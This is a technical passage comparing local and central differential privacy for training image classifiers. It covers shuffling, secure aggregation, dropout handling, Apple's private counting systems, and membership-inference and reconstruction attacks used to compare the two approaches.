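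The encoder and classifier were trained on the CIFAR-10 training images, which were treated as public, and only the test images were protected. The next table shows results for test images with a strong change in brightness, using vectors of 64 numbers. Without noise, accuracy is 83.7%. The last column gives the calculated accuracy of a simpler method, in which the phone runs the public classifier itself and applies randomized response to the predicted class.

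| ε per image | PrivUnit | PrivUnit with reshaping | Randomized response on the predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 14.1% | 20.8% |
| 5 | 22.3% | 37.5% | 79.0% |
| 7.5 | 29.3% | 49.8% | 83.2% |
| 10 | 36.2% | 58.4% | 83.6% |

Reshaping raises accuracy by about 20 points at ε = 7.5, and with Laplace noise it raises accuracy from 11.8% to 19.9%. The simpler method is far more accurate at every privacy budget because it has to hide only one of ten classes. The phone already runs the encoder, so the final classifier is a small addition. Reshaping is more useful when the service keeps its real classifier secret and a public one can stand in for it, or when several classifiers need the same vector.

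### Predicting accuracy before adding noise

*Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (Zheng and Hu, 2026) estimates how often a fixed classifier will give the same answer when its input is noisy. The method finds how far an input can move before the classifier's answer changes, then calculates the probability that the noise stays within that distance.

Suppose a classifier takes one number between 0 and 1 and gives the same answer for every input from 0.2 to 0.8. An input of 0.5 can move by up to θ = 0.3 in either direction without changing the answer. Laplace noise at privacy budget ε keeps the input within that range with probability 1 − e^{−θε}, which is about 45% at ε = 2. The piecewise mechanism, which usually reports a value from a narrow interval around the true one, keeps it within the range about 85% of the time.

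For real classifiers, Zheng and Hu estimate θ by testing thousands of random points around the input. They then widen the safe region separately for each number, which helps when some numbers affect the classifier's output more than others. For one patient in a stroke dataset, a logistic regression gave the same prediction for any body mass index, so only the noise on the patient's age could change the prediction.

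The predictions came close to measured accuracy when the noise affected just two numbers, such as age and body mass index. They were much too low for MNIST digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. The method requires every number to stay within its safe range, so for Laplace noise on d numbers with the same θ, the guaranteed accuracy is roughly

$$\left(1-e^{-\theta\varepsilon}\right)^d .$$

To guarantee a correct answer half the time with θ = 0.3, each of 49 pixels would need ε ≈ 14, or about 700 for the whole image. Real classifiers often give the right answer even when some pixels leave the safe range, so their measured accuracy is higher than predicted. The predictions still ranked the randomizers correctly, usually with the piecewise mechanism first. But a vector of 64 numbers is longer than the 49 pixels for which the predictions were poor.

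The privacy in the MNIST test was also very weak. Zheng and Hu state ε for each pixel, so ε = 4 adds up to 196 for the whole image. They allowed the phone to send the original image with probability 0.1, which would expose the images of one person in ten.

### What the private images can still teach

With a good public encoder, the private images may contribute little. In the experiments by Ha and colleagues, the classifier learns only from public data. In the method of Mansbridge and colleagues, the private reports mainly help the collector work out which labels belong to its auxiliary images. A collector that already has similar images could instead pay someone to label a few hundred of them.

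Private reports are more valuable when they contain information the auxiliary images lack. Mansbridge and colleagues tested this by leaving one class out of the encoder's training, then collecting private images of that class. A classifier had to separate the new class from the other nine. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 82.8% at ε = 1 and 89.3% at ε = 10, compared with about 50% at ε = 1 for methods that add noise to the pixels. On MNIST, its accuracy was only 55.8% at ε = 1 but 84.0% at ε = 10.

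This is good evidence that an encoder can handle a class it has never seen, but the CIFAR-10 test was fairly easy because the missing class was trucks and the encoder had already trained on pictures of cars.

Medical images could differ much more from the encoder's training data, which may be why the CLIP-type network that Mokhtari and colleagues tested did so badly on retinal photographs. If an encoder discards the texture at the edge of a mole, a harmless mole and a suspicious one may produce the same vector, and adding more phones cannot recover the difference. A central trainer can correct this by adjusting the whole network on private images. Doing the same in the local model would require the phones to send noisy gradients.

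One hospital could instead train the encoder on its own patients' images under central DP and give it to everyone else. Mansbridge and colleagues tried a version of this and found that using a privately trained encoder still clearly outperformed adding noise to the raw data.

Even with a suitable encoder, the clinic should consider asking for volunteers. If 50,000 noisy vectors of 64 numbers at ε = 1 are worth about 120 clean ones, then 120 patients who agree to share their photographs without added noise could train the classifier about as well. At ε = 8, it would take nearly 6,000 such patients.

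## Getting close to central accuracy without a trusted collector

Local DP needs so much noise partly because the collector can see who sent each report. If the clinic received only anonymous reports, or only their sum, each phone could add far less noise for the same protection. People would still have to trust whatever anonymizes or adds up the reports, but that takes less trust than letting a clinic hold all their photographs.

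### Shuffling the reports

In the shuffle model, phones randomize their data, encrypt the resulting reports so that only the clinic can read them, and send them to an intermediary called a shuffler. The shuffler removes the senders' identities and passes the reports to the clinic in random order, so the clinic can't tell which of the 50,000 people sent any one of them.

*Hiding Among the Clones* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2020) calculates how much privacy this adds. Suppose the clinic knows every photograph except one, and wants to know whether the last phone holds x or x′. All phones use a randomizer with a local budget of ε₀. By the local definition, a phone with any other photograph sends a given report at least e^(−ε₀) times as often as a phone with x or x′. So each of the other phones acts, with probability e^(−ε₀), exactly as if it held x or x′. Feldman and colleagues call these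 reports clones. The clinic has to detect one extra report among a random number of clones, which is hard when there are many of them.

For n phones, they prove that the shuffled reports are (ε, δ)-differentially private with

$$\varepsilon\le\ln\!\Big(1+8\,(2p-1)\big(\sqrt{c\,\ln(4/\delta)}+c\big)\Big).$$

Here p = e^(ε₀)/(e^(ε₀) + 1) is the probability of a true answer in binary randomized response at ε₀, and c = e^(ε₀)/n is about one over the expected number of clones. The bound holds when ε₀ is at most ln(n/(16 ln(2/δ))). The table applies the formula to the clinic's 50,000 phones, with δ = 0.00001.

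| Local ε₀ | Expected number of clones | ε after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,400 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 6,800 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 920 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 340 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 17 | formula does not apply |

The formula applies only up to ε₀ ≈ 5.5. At ε₀ = 8, the 17 or so clones divide between x and x′, and there is a chance of about 0.0002 that none matches x′, in which case the last phone's report stands out. Since 0.0002 is larger than δ, the clone argument still gives an ε of almost 8, so shuffling gains very little. The clinic would need about 580,000 phones to use the formula at ε₀ = 8. By the same reasoning, shuffling can't help the image methods whose whole-image ε is 1,024 or more.

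Shuffling reduces error substantially at smaller privacy budgets. If each phone reports one bit at ε₀ = 5 and the reports are shuffled, the clinic's count of people with suspicious moles is off by about 18. At about the same overall ε, the count would be off by 215 with purely local reports and by 1.4 with a trusted clinic. Shuffling also helps with photographs, but the error remains considerably larger than a trusted collector's. For the average of 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, each scaled to length 1, the PrivUnitG formula gives an error of length 0.62 with purely local reports and 0.13 with shuffled ones. A trusted collector's error would be 0.011.

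Phones can get closer to central accuracy by sending several messages each. Wagner (2025), in *Learning from End User Data with Shuffled Differential Privacy over Kernel Densities*, notes that the best shuffled protocols for counting bits essentially match it, and builds a classifier from them:

1. The clinic publishes a list of random functions, each of which turns a feature vector into a number in a fixed range.
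2. Each phone applies the functions to its own vector and converts every result into a random bit, which is more likely to be 1 if the number is high.
3. The phones and the shuffler count the ones for each function privately.
4. From these counts, the clinic can estimate how similar any new vector is, on average, to the training vectors of each class. It picks the class with the highest similarity.

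Wagner proves that the error in the estimated similarity can be as small as order √ln(1/δ)/(εn), whatever the vectors' dimension. The dimension affects only the computing time, because the clinic estimates one similarity at a time and never the average vector. Raw photographs would still be a poor choice of vector, since two pictures of the same kind of mole may have little in common pixel by pixel.

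In these protocols each phone adds less noise when more people take part, so it needs the number of participants in advance. If some drop out, the others lose the promised guarantee. Wagner therefore adds a preliminary sign-up round.

People have to trust the shuffler not to collude with the collector, as *Differential Privacy for Network Assortativity* (2025) states. If the two collude, a phone whose randomizer satisfies local DP keeps its local guarantee of ε₀, but a phone in a multi-message protocol may have almost no guarantee, because its messages need not satisfy local DP. Operators can reduce the risk by passing messages through a chain of independent relays or by running the shuffler inside protected hardware.

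### Revealing only the sum

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives a server only the sum of the phones' messages. The phones agree on random masks that add up to zero, and each phone adds its mask to its message. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number m, like the hours on a clock, so a masked message looks completely random.

Suppose m = 100 and three phones hold the values 5, 8 and 4. Their masks are 61, 27 and 12, which add up to 100 and so count as zero. The phones send 66, 35 and 16. The server's total is 117, which wraps around to 17, the correct sum.

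An exact sum can still reveal information about a person, so the phones also add noise. Each phone can add just a small share of the noise needed, because the server sees only the total. Researchers call this combination distributed differential privacy.

In the clinic's DP-SGD example, the sum of 4,096 gradients needs noise with a standard deviation of 3 in every entry. If each phone adds noise with a standard deviation of 3/√4,096, or 0.047, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 3. The noise in the averaged gradient then has a length of 0.73, the same as with a trusted clinic. With purely local noise, where each phone adds a standard deviation of 3, the length would be 47. The mask is essential because a single unmasked message with so little noise would have an ε of about 1,100.

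Random batches improve privacy only against outsiders, as they do with purely local noise, so the total ε is about 15 against outsiders but 91 against the server. The next table shows the noise needed to reduce ε against the server to 15 as well. For the trusted clinic, the ε of 15 applies only to outsiders.

| Method | Phones per step | Noise added by each phone | Length of noise in the averaged gradient |
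|---|---|---|---|
| Local DP | 4,096 | 10.5 | 164 |
| Secure aggregation | 4,096 | 0.16 | 2.6 |
| Secure aggregation | 50,000 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Trusted clinic | 4,096 | none | 0.73 |

Secure aggregation can therefore match the trusted clinic's accuracy exactly, but only if every phone takes part in every step. This requires about 12 times as many messages, each with a million entries.

### Noise in whole numbers

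Secure aggregation works with whole numbers, while gradients and Gaussian noise have decimals. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, designed a version of the Gaussian mechanism that fits. Each phone does the following:

1. It clips its vector to a fixed length and divides it by a small step size, which sets how finely it will round.
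2. It flips the signs of some entries, using a random pattern that all phones share, and rotates the vector. This spreads the length evenly over the entries, so that few sums are large enough to wrap around.
3. It rounds each entry up or down at random. For example, 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30% and 42 otherwise, which keeps the average correct. Rounding can lengthen the vector, and a longer vector needs more noise, so the phone rounds again if the result exceeds a limit.
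4. It adds noise from a discrete Gaussian distribution, a bell curve that takes only whole-number values.
5. It reduces every entry modulo m and passes the result to secure aggregation.

The server reverses the rotation and the scaling once it has the sum. A larger m makes the messages longer but allows finer rounding and fewer wrap-around errors.

The sum of several discrete Gaussians is not quite a discrete Gaussian, which complicates the privacy proof. Kairouz and colleagues show that the difference is tiny. When two with a variance of 3 each are added, no probability is off by more than about one part in a trillion. With a large enough m, the squared error in the sum is of the same order as under central DP. *The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu, 2021) avoids the complication by using the difference between two random counts as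 noise. Adding such noise terms together gives noise of exactly the same form, and accuracy is as good as with ordinary Gaussian noise.

Kairouz and colleagues tested image classification on 671,585 handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes, produced by 3,400 writers. In each of 1,500 rounds, 100 writers trained a network with about a million parameters. The privacy guarantee covers everything that one writer contributed. With 16 bits or fewer per entry, their method was essentially as accurate as a trusted server adding ordinary Gaussian noise. A slight gap remained in one setting at ε = 3, which they attribute partly to looser privacy accounting for their own method.

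This is strong evidence that rounding and splitting the noise reduce accuracy only slightly. The stated ε is less reassuring, because it holds only if nobody knows which writers took part in a round. Kairouz and colleagues acknowledge that the server usually has this information. An ε of 3 against outsiders here corresponds to more than 20 against the server, by the accounting formula. Their δ is also high, at one over the number of writers.

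### Dropouts and dishonest participants

Phones often lose their connection or run low on battery, and when a phone drops out, its share of the noise is missing from the sum. If half the phones drop out, the noise in the sum shrinks by 29%. Participants who secretly tell the server what noise they added have the same effect, so Kairouz and colleagues count only trustworthy phones in their privacy theorem. An earlier scheme was much more fragile because all phones derived identical noise from one secret seed, so a single curious participant who worked out the noise could remove it from the sum.

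Jiang, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy*, measured the effects of dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They simulated 100 participants whose availability followed records from real mobile devices, and sampled 16 per round. A planned ε of 6 rose to 8.6 on CIFAR-10 and 7.9 on CIFAR-100. Stopping training when the privacy budget ran out lowered accuracy by 19% to 29% compared with training without privacy. Planning for half the participants to drop out worked well on CIFAR-10 but noticeably reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100.

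Their solution is to add too much noise and then remove the surplus. Suppose the system should tolerate losing eight of 16 phones. Each phone adds enough noise for any eight to reach the required total, but divides it into separate components, each generated from a short random seed. If all 16 stay connected, the summed noise has twice the required variance. The phones then send the server the seeds for the surplus components, and the server regenerates and subtracts them. Sending seeds takes much less data than sending the noise itself, which has as many entries as the network has parameters.

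Jiang and colleagues found that secure aggregation took 86% to 91% of the training time even without this extra protection. They made the whole process up to 2.4 times as fast by overlapping computation with communication.

A dishonest server could also exploit how the protocol handles dropouts. When a phone drops out, the others help the server reconstruct its mask so that the remaining masks still cancel. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes how a server could falsely report a phone as missing, obtain its mask and uncover its message. As a defence, each phone uses two masks, and the others agree to reveal only one of them.

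The server could also invent participants. If 4,095 of the 4,096 phones in a batch were fake, it could subtract their contributions and read the last gradient almost exactly. Jiang and colleagues therefore have phones check one another's digital signatures. With this design, people don't need to trust the server with their data, but they still have to trust the cryptography, the software on their own phones, and most of the other participants.

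### Noise that protects only the model

With input perturbation, each person still adds only a little noise to a record, but sends the noisy record openly instead of through secure aggregation. The amount of noise is chosen to protect the finished model.

Fukuchi, Tran and Sakuma (2017), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization with Input Perturbation*, show how to get close to central accuracy without a trusted collector for models with a quadratic error, such as least-squares regression. Each of n people independently adds noise with variance proportional to 1/n, so the total noise is about what a trusted collector would have added. The trained model has a privacy guarantee of ε, but each record's guarantee against the collector is only of order √(nε), where a larger value means weaker privacy. For 50,000 people and ε = 1, that is about 224, ignoring constant factors.

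Kang, Tong and colleagues (2020), in *Input Perturbation*, cut the noise much further and cover more kinds of model. In their method the noise added to each value has a standard deviation of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)}}{n\,\varepsilon},$$

where T is the number of training steps. They promise "some kind of privacy" for the original record but give no local ε.

The local privacy guarantee would be very weak. With n = 50,000, T = 100, ε = 1 and all constants set to one, the noise is 0.0007 per value. In a CIFAR-10 picture scaled to length 1, a typical value is 0.018, so anyone could recognize the noisy picture. The Gaussian accounting formula gives a local ε of about four million. The method adds no noise to the label, so the clinic would also see every doctor's verdict. In practice, people would have to trust the collector almost as much as under central DP.

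The guarantee for the model is doubtful too. The proof treats the noise as one vector added to every record. If the records shared their noise, anyone who knew one original record could work out the noise and recover all the others. If each phone draws its own noise, most of it averages out, and the gradient contains only about 1/224 as much noise as the proof assumes. The proof also assumes fresh noise at every training step, but the method adds noise only once.

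Kang and colleagues report accuracy close to that of central methods on six datasets, including census and banking records. They did not test images, and without a sound proof we can't tell what level of privacy the method provides at that accuracy.

### What Apple learns from people's photographs

Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a system that combines local noise with secure aggregation. The system learns what people photograph at popular places so that the Photos app can choose better cover pictures. Apple began with purely local DP but found that the noise hid everything except the most prominent signal.

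The phone never sends a photograph. For users who opt in, the system works as follows:

1. A network on the phone labels photographs with categories such as "person" or "sky".
2. The phone picks one past photograph at random and takes a single pair of location and category from it, such as Central Park and "person".
3. It writes the pair as a long row of bits with a single 1, and flips each bit with a fixed probability.
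4. It splits the row into two shares, each of which looks random on its own, and encrypts them with different keys.
5. Two servers, the "leader" and the "helper", each add up the shares they receive. They publish their totals only if enough phones took part.

The two totals together give a noisy count for every pair. With groups of 150,000 phones, Apple estimated the frequencies of 4.5 million pairs at 1.5 million locations. Each server also independently adds noise, so the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on trusting either one. Since nobody can inspect a single phone's report, the servers use a cryptographic check to reject malformed reports that could distort the counts.

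Users have to trust that no single party holds both keys, and Apple does not name the organisations that run the two servers. A party with both keys could read each phone's row of bits, which only the local noise would then protect. The guarantee covers only one table of counts, and Apple lists adding up the privacy loss over several tables as future work.

This is large-scale evidence that private counting works, but the system does not train an image classifier on private photographs. Apple collects only a sample of the outputs of a classifier already on the phone.

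Apple collects an even shorter signal for its image-generation features. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes how Apple finds popular requests for Genmoji, custom emoji that users create by describing them. Apple randomly selects phones whose owners have opted in and checks whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on them. Each phone sends either the true answer or a random one. Apple sets the noise so that it can see a term only when hundreds of people use it.

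The phone randomizes its answer about a few words, and the generated picture and the user's photographs stay on the phone. Apple planned to extend the method to other features, including its image generator, Image Playground. Apple says it receives the answers without an IP address or account identifier, so users have to trust the system that removes them as well as the software that adds the noise.

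## Comparing the two by attacks instead of by ε

Most comparisons of accuracy between local and central differential privacy use equal ε. Some researchers think this is the wrong basis, because ε describes a worst case in which the attacker knows every other record and has unlimited computing power. Real attackers have less knowledge and less computing power.

Local DP releases noisy reports, while central DP releases only a trained network. An outsider who sees only a network trained on local reports has a harder task than the collector, who sees the reports themselves, so the local ε overstates the risk from outsiders. Instead of comparing ε, one can attack the trained networks and compare the accuracy of those that resist the attacks equally well.

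### Membership inference

Most such tests use membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. If a clinic trained its network only on cancer patients, a successful attack would reveal a diagnosis. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define it as a game:

1. A trainer draws a training set from some population and trains a network on it.
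2. The trainer flips a coin to choose between a record from the training set and a fresh one from the same population.
3. The attacker receives that record with its label and may query the network.
4. The attacker guesses whether the record was in the training set.

The simplest attack guesses "yes" when the network's error on the record is low, because training reduces the error on the training records.

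Differential privacy limits every such attack, but the limit is weak at large ε. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, note that at ε = 7 an attacker could in theory be right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet known attacks often fail against networks with ε of 8 or more. The objection is based on this difference between the theoretical limit and practice.

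### Four datasets and one attack

In 2021, Bernau, Robl and colleagues made the comparison in *Comparing local and central differential privacy using membership inference attacks*. They used four datasets:

| Data | What the network predicts | Values per record | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Hospital Stays | a patient's main procedure | 6,170–6,382 yes/no entries | 100–300 |
| Purchases | a shopper's customer group | 600 yes/no entries | 10–100 |
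| Skewed Purchases | the same, for artificial shoppers | 600 yes/no entries | 10–100 |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) | whose face it is | 62,500 grey pixels | 20–100 |

For central DP, they trained with noise multipliers of 0.5, 2, 4, 6 and 16. For local DP, they applied randomized response to every yes/no entry, with a budget ε_i of 3, 2, 1, 0.5 or 0.1 per entry. For the faces, they added Laplace noise instead.

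The attack, which Milad Nasr and co-authors had designed earlier, is "white-box", meaning the attacker can see inside the network. The attacker already knows half the members of the training set and an equal number of non-members. For each of these records, the attacker notes the network's output, error and gradient, then uses them to train a second network to tell members from non-members.

Bernau and colleagues scored the attack by average precision (AP). Precision is the share of records flagged as members that really are members, and AP averages it over all thresholds. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

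They also defined a ratio, φ, of privacy gained to accuracy lost. With A for the network's test accuracy, K for the number of classes and a subscript 0 for training without noise,

$$\varphi=\frac{(AP_0-AP_\varepsilon)/(AP_0-0.5)}{(A_0-A_\varepsilon)/(A_0-1/K)} .$$

The ratio φ divides the share of the attacker's advantage that the noise removes by the share of the network's accuracy above random guessing that the noise removes. A φ above 1 means the attacker loses proportionally more than the network. φ is capped at 2 because it would otherwise be infinite when accuracy does not fall.

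On the hospital and shopping data, local and central DP gave similar accuracy for similar resistance to the attack. With 300 procedures, the attack's AP fell from 0.77 to 0.51 both at a central ε of 2.1 and at a local ε_i of 1, which adds up to 6,382 per patient. With 50 customer groups, it fell from 0.67 to 0.54 both at a central ε of 1.8 and at a local total of 600. Bernau and colleagues conclude that ε alone is unsuitable for choosing between local and central DP, and that local DP can be a meaningful alternative despite its much larger ε values.

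On the hospital data, φ was about 1.5 for both models when AP reached 0.5. At that point the attacker had no advantage left, so by the formula both models had lost 1/1.5, or two-thirds, of their accuracy above guessing.

Local DP did better on Skewed Purchases, but that test is flawed because the artificial training shoppers buy most products with probability 0.2 and the test shoppers buy the same products with probability 0.5. Randomized response at ε_i = 1 turns the 0.2 into 0.36, so the noise makes the training data look more like the test data. The attack also used the test shoppers as its non-members, so anyone could tell members from non-members by counting purchases. With ten groups, AP was still 0.97 at a central ε of 0.4, far above what that guarantee allows for real membership inference.

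### The result for faces

Central DP clearly did better on the only image dataset. At an AP of 0.5, φ was about 1.5 for central DP and 1.1 for local DP. Accuracy fell more smoothly under central noise, and with 50 people central DP was more accurate at every level of resistance to attack. Under heavy noise, both networks predicted the most common person for every image.

The local ε values that Bernau and colleagues report for faces need recalculating. They write that local DP stopped the attack at ε = 6,250, and their table lists a range from 6,250 to 62.5 million, which they explain as 62,500 pixels times ε_i. But their graphs show ε_i from 1 to 10,000, which would give a range from 62,500 to 625 million.

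None of these figures follows from the noise the researchers describe. They used Fan's pixelization with single-pixel cells and set it to protect differences of at most 250 pixels between images. Each pixel received Laplace noise of scale 255 × 250/ε_i. A whole image contains 250 groups of 250 pixels, so its ε is 250 times ε_i, or between 250 and 2.5 million.

The table uses these corrected values for the test with 50 people. The central values would roughly double under the replacement definition. Accuracy is measured on the training images, so it includes whatever the network has memorized.

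| Noise | Whole-image ε | Attack AP | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.89 | 100% |
| central | 70.4 | 0.59 | 87% |
| central | 3.9 | 0.52 | 50% |
| central | 1.7 | 0.50 | 28% |
| local, ε_i = 10,000 | 2.5 million | 0.87 | 100% |
| local, ε_i = 1,000 | 250,000 | 0.57 | 96% |
| local, ε_i = 100 | 25,000 | 0.51 | 18% |
| local, ε_i = 10 | 2,500 | 0.53 | 17% |

Local noise brings the attack close to chance at an ε roughly 10,000 times the central one. At that noise level, however, the network no longer recognizes faces, so it has no information about individual faces to leak. A program could be right 19% of the time without recognizing anyone, by always naming the most photographed person, who appears in 530 of the 2,773 pictures.

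φ partly hides this, because it measures accuracy from a random guess, which is right 2% of the time here. By the formula, the program that always gives the same name would score at least 1.2, so local DP's 1.1 is no achievement.

The local method was also weak. It added independent noise to raw pixels, and the study tested only noise levels a factor of ten apart, so a better setting may lie between 100 and 1,000. The study did not test short feature vectors, which lose much less accuracy.

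### How much one attack can show

The failure of one attack doesn't show that others would fail. The ranking in this study also changed with the set-up. An earlier version, *Assessing Differentially Private Deep Learning with Membership Inference* (Bernau, Grassal and colleagues, 2020), used a weaker attack in which the attacker saw only the network's answers. On the hospital data, local noise came close to stopping that attack only at ε_i = 0.1. In the 2021 version, which used different training settings, a stronger attack was already near chance at ε_i = 3.

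Bernau (2022), in *Improved Usability of Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, repeated the tests in federated learning with four participants. Central DP did strictly better than local DP on the hospital data, where the two had tied before. The results overlapped on the face images of 50 people, where central DP had previously done better.

An attack's average accuracy can also hide serious leaks. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that is always right about 0.1% of people and guesses about the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first exposes anybody. They therefore count how many members an attack identifies while mislabeling at most 0.1% of non-members as members.

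The paper's own attack, LiRA, trains many networks with and without the target record, then checks which group the real network's error on that record resembles more. On CIFAR-10 networks trained without differential privacy, LiRA finds 8.4% of members at that false-positive rate. The simpler attack, which guesses that records with low error are members, finds none at that rate, although it guesses right 59% of the time on average.

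Even 8.4% is an average over images. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) used 20,000 CIFAR-10 networks to measure the risk for each image separately. The average rate was 4%, but the rate for the most vulnerable image was 99.9%. Mislabeled and unusual pictures, such as a ship on land, were the easiest to detect. Bernau and colleagues' AP could be close to 0.5 even if a few people with images like these remained exposed.

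Newer attacks have not overturned the finding that DP-SGD resists membership inference well. *DIME* (2026) tested five attacks on image generators trained on 1,000 face photographs, and all fell to near chance at ε = 1, 4 and 10. That result is again an average, but *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) targeted a single picture that should be easy to detect, a CIFAR-10 cat labeled as a deer. The attack was right for 154 of 300 networks (51%), which were trained in 150 pairs with a variant of DP-SGD.

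Noise can also stop known attacks without giving a useful privacy guarantee. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and ignored ε, which can exceed 100 million at such settings. Their version reached at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and still resisted their attacks better than five defences with no formal guarantee. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) found that clipping gradients without adding noise considerably weakened its attack but also reduced accuracy.

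These results support the claim that ε overstates the practical risk, but this applies to central DP too. If the standard is resistance to known attacks, a central trainer can also use a very large ε, which gives higher accuracy than the 80.4% that LDP-Slicing reports for CIFAR-10.

### The collector as attacker

Attacks on the finished network don't measure what the collector can learn, even though local DP is meant to protect against the collector. The collector has every noisy report, and together these reports can reveal much more than the network trained on them.

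Lowy and colleagues' explanation of why a large ε can be safe does not apply when the attacker is the collector. They consider an attacker who knows only a pool of records, half of which went into the training set. Uncertainty about which other records were used hides the target. In one of their examples, a mechanism with ε = 7.5 protects against this attacker as well as ε = 0.1 would in the worst case. But they also prove that this advantage disappears when the dataset has a single record, as in a local report, because there are no other records to be unsure about.

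Suppose the collector in the face experiment knows that a report came from one of two photographs, which differ by 50 grey levels in every pixel. At ε_i = 100, the noise has a scale of 638 grey levels, so a single pixel provides almost no evidence of which photograph was used. Over 62,500 pixels, however, the evidence typically shifts the odds by a factor of about e^187. The collector could tell the photographs apart with near certainty, while the attack on the network scored 0.51 at the same setting.

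At ε_i = 10, the typical factor is only about 7, which is real protection. But the network is useless at that setting.

Researchers can test how much a collector can infer from randomized reports. *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2023) describes a tool that randomizes two chosen values many times and lets an attacker guess the original from each report. The logarithm of the ratio of correct to false identifications gives a lower bound on ε. Such tests work only for fairly small budgets. With a million trials per value and 95% confidence, they could not confirm an ε above about 12.5, let alone one in the thousands.

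Local noise can also fail to stop other attacks. Naseri and colleagues found that both local and central noise protected against Nasr's attack in federated learning. Their local noise did not stop property inference, which looks for general features of a participant's data, because its guarantee covered single records. Central noise with a guarantee that covers all of a participant's data should stop it, but they found no setting that did so with acceptable accuracy.

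### Reconstructing the picture

A reconstruction attack tries to recover the photograph itself. This is harder than membership inference, and a moderate ε protects much better against reconstruction.

The limit follows from the definition of differential privacy. A network trained without a photograph contains nothing specific to it, so an attacker could only guess blindly, with some success probability κ. Adding the photograph to the training set can multiply that probability by at most e^ε, apart from δ:

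$$\Pr[\text{successful reconstruction}]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\kappa+\delta .$$

With DP-SGD at ε = 8, a one-in-a-million guess can therefore succeed at most 0.3% of the time, plus δ. The corresponding limit on membership inference is 99.97%, which is too high to be useful. A trainer who worries mainly about reconstruction can reasonably accept ε = 8. At ε = 20, even the one-in-a-million guess has no useful limit.

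The same bound applies to a local report with a whole-image guarantee, so in this respect equal ε values give equal protection, though against different attackers. At ε = 8, an attacker gains at most 11.5 bits, enough to pick one picture out of about 3,000. At ε = 25,000, the limit is about 4.5 kilobytes, which can hold a small compressed photograph.

*Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on federated learning that seems to contradict the bound. A dishonest server alters the network it sends to participants so that their gradients carry more of each picture. The attack keeps only the main subject, which leaves less for clipping to shrink. It also creates gradient entries that would be zero without noise, measures the noise in them, and uses this to clean up the picture. The paper reports that the attack recovers the main content of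 participants' pictures at ε = 10, where earlier attacks recovered only noise.

If that ε covered everything the server received about a picture, the attacker could learn only about 14 bits about it, far too few to reconstruct an unfamiliar photograph. The stated ε therefore probably covers less, such as one message out of many. Another possible explanation is that participants clip the gradient of the whole batch instead of each picture's gradient. A single picture can then dominate the batch's gradient, and noise meant to hide a small share of the batch would be too weak to hide that picture.
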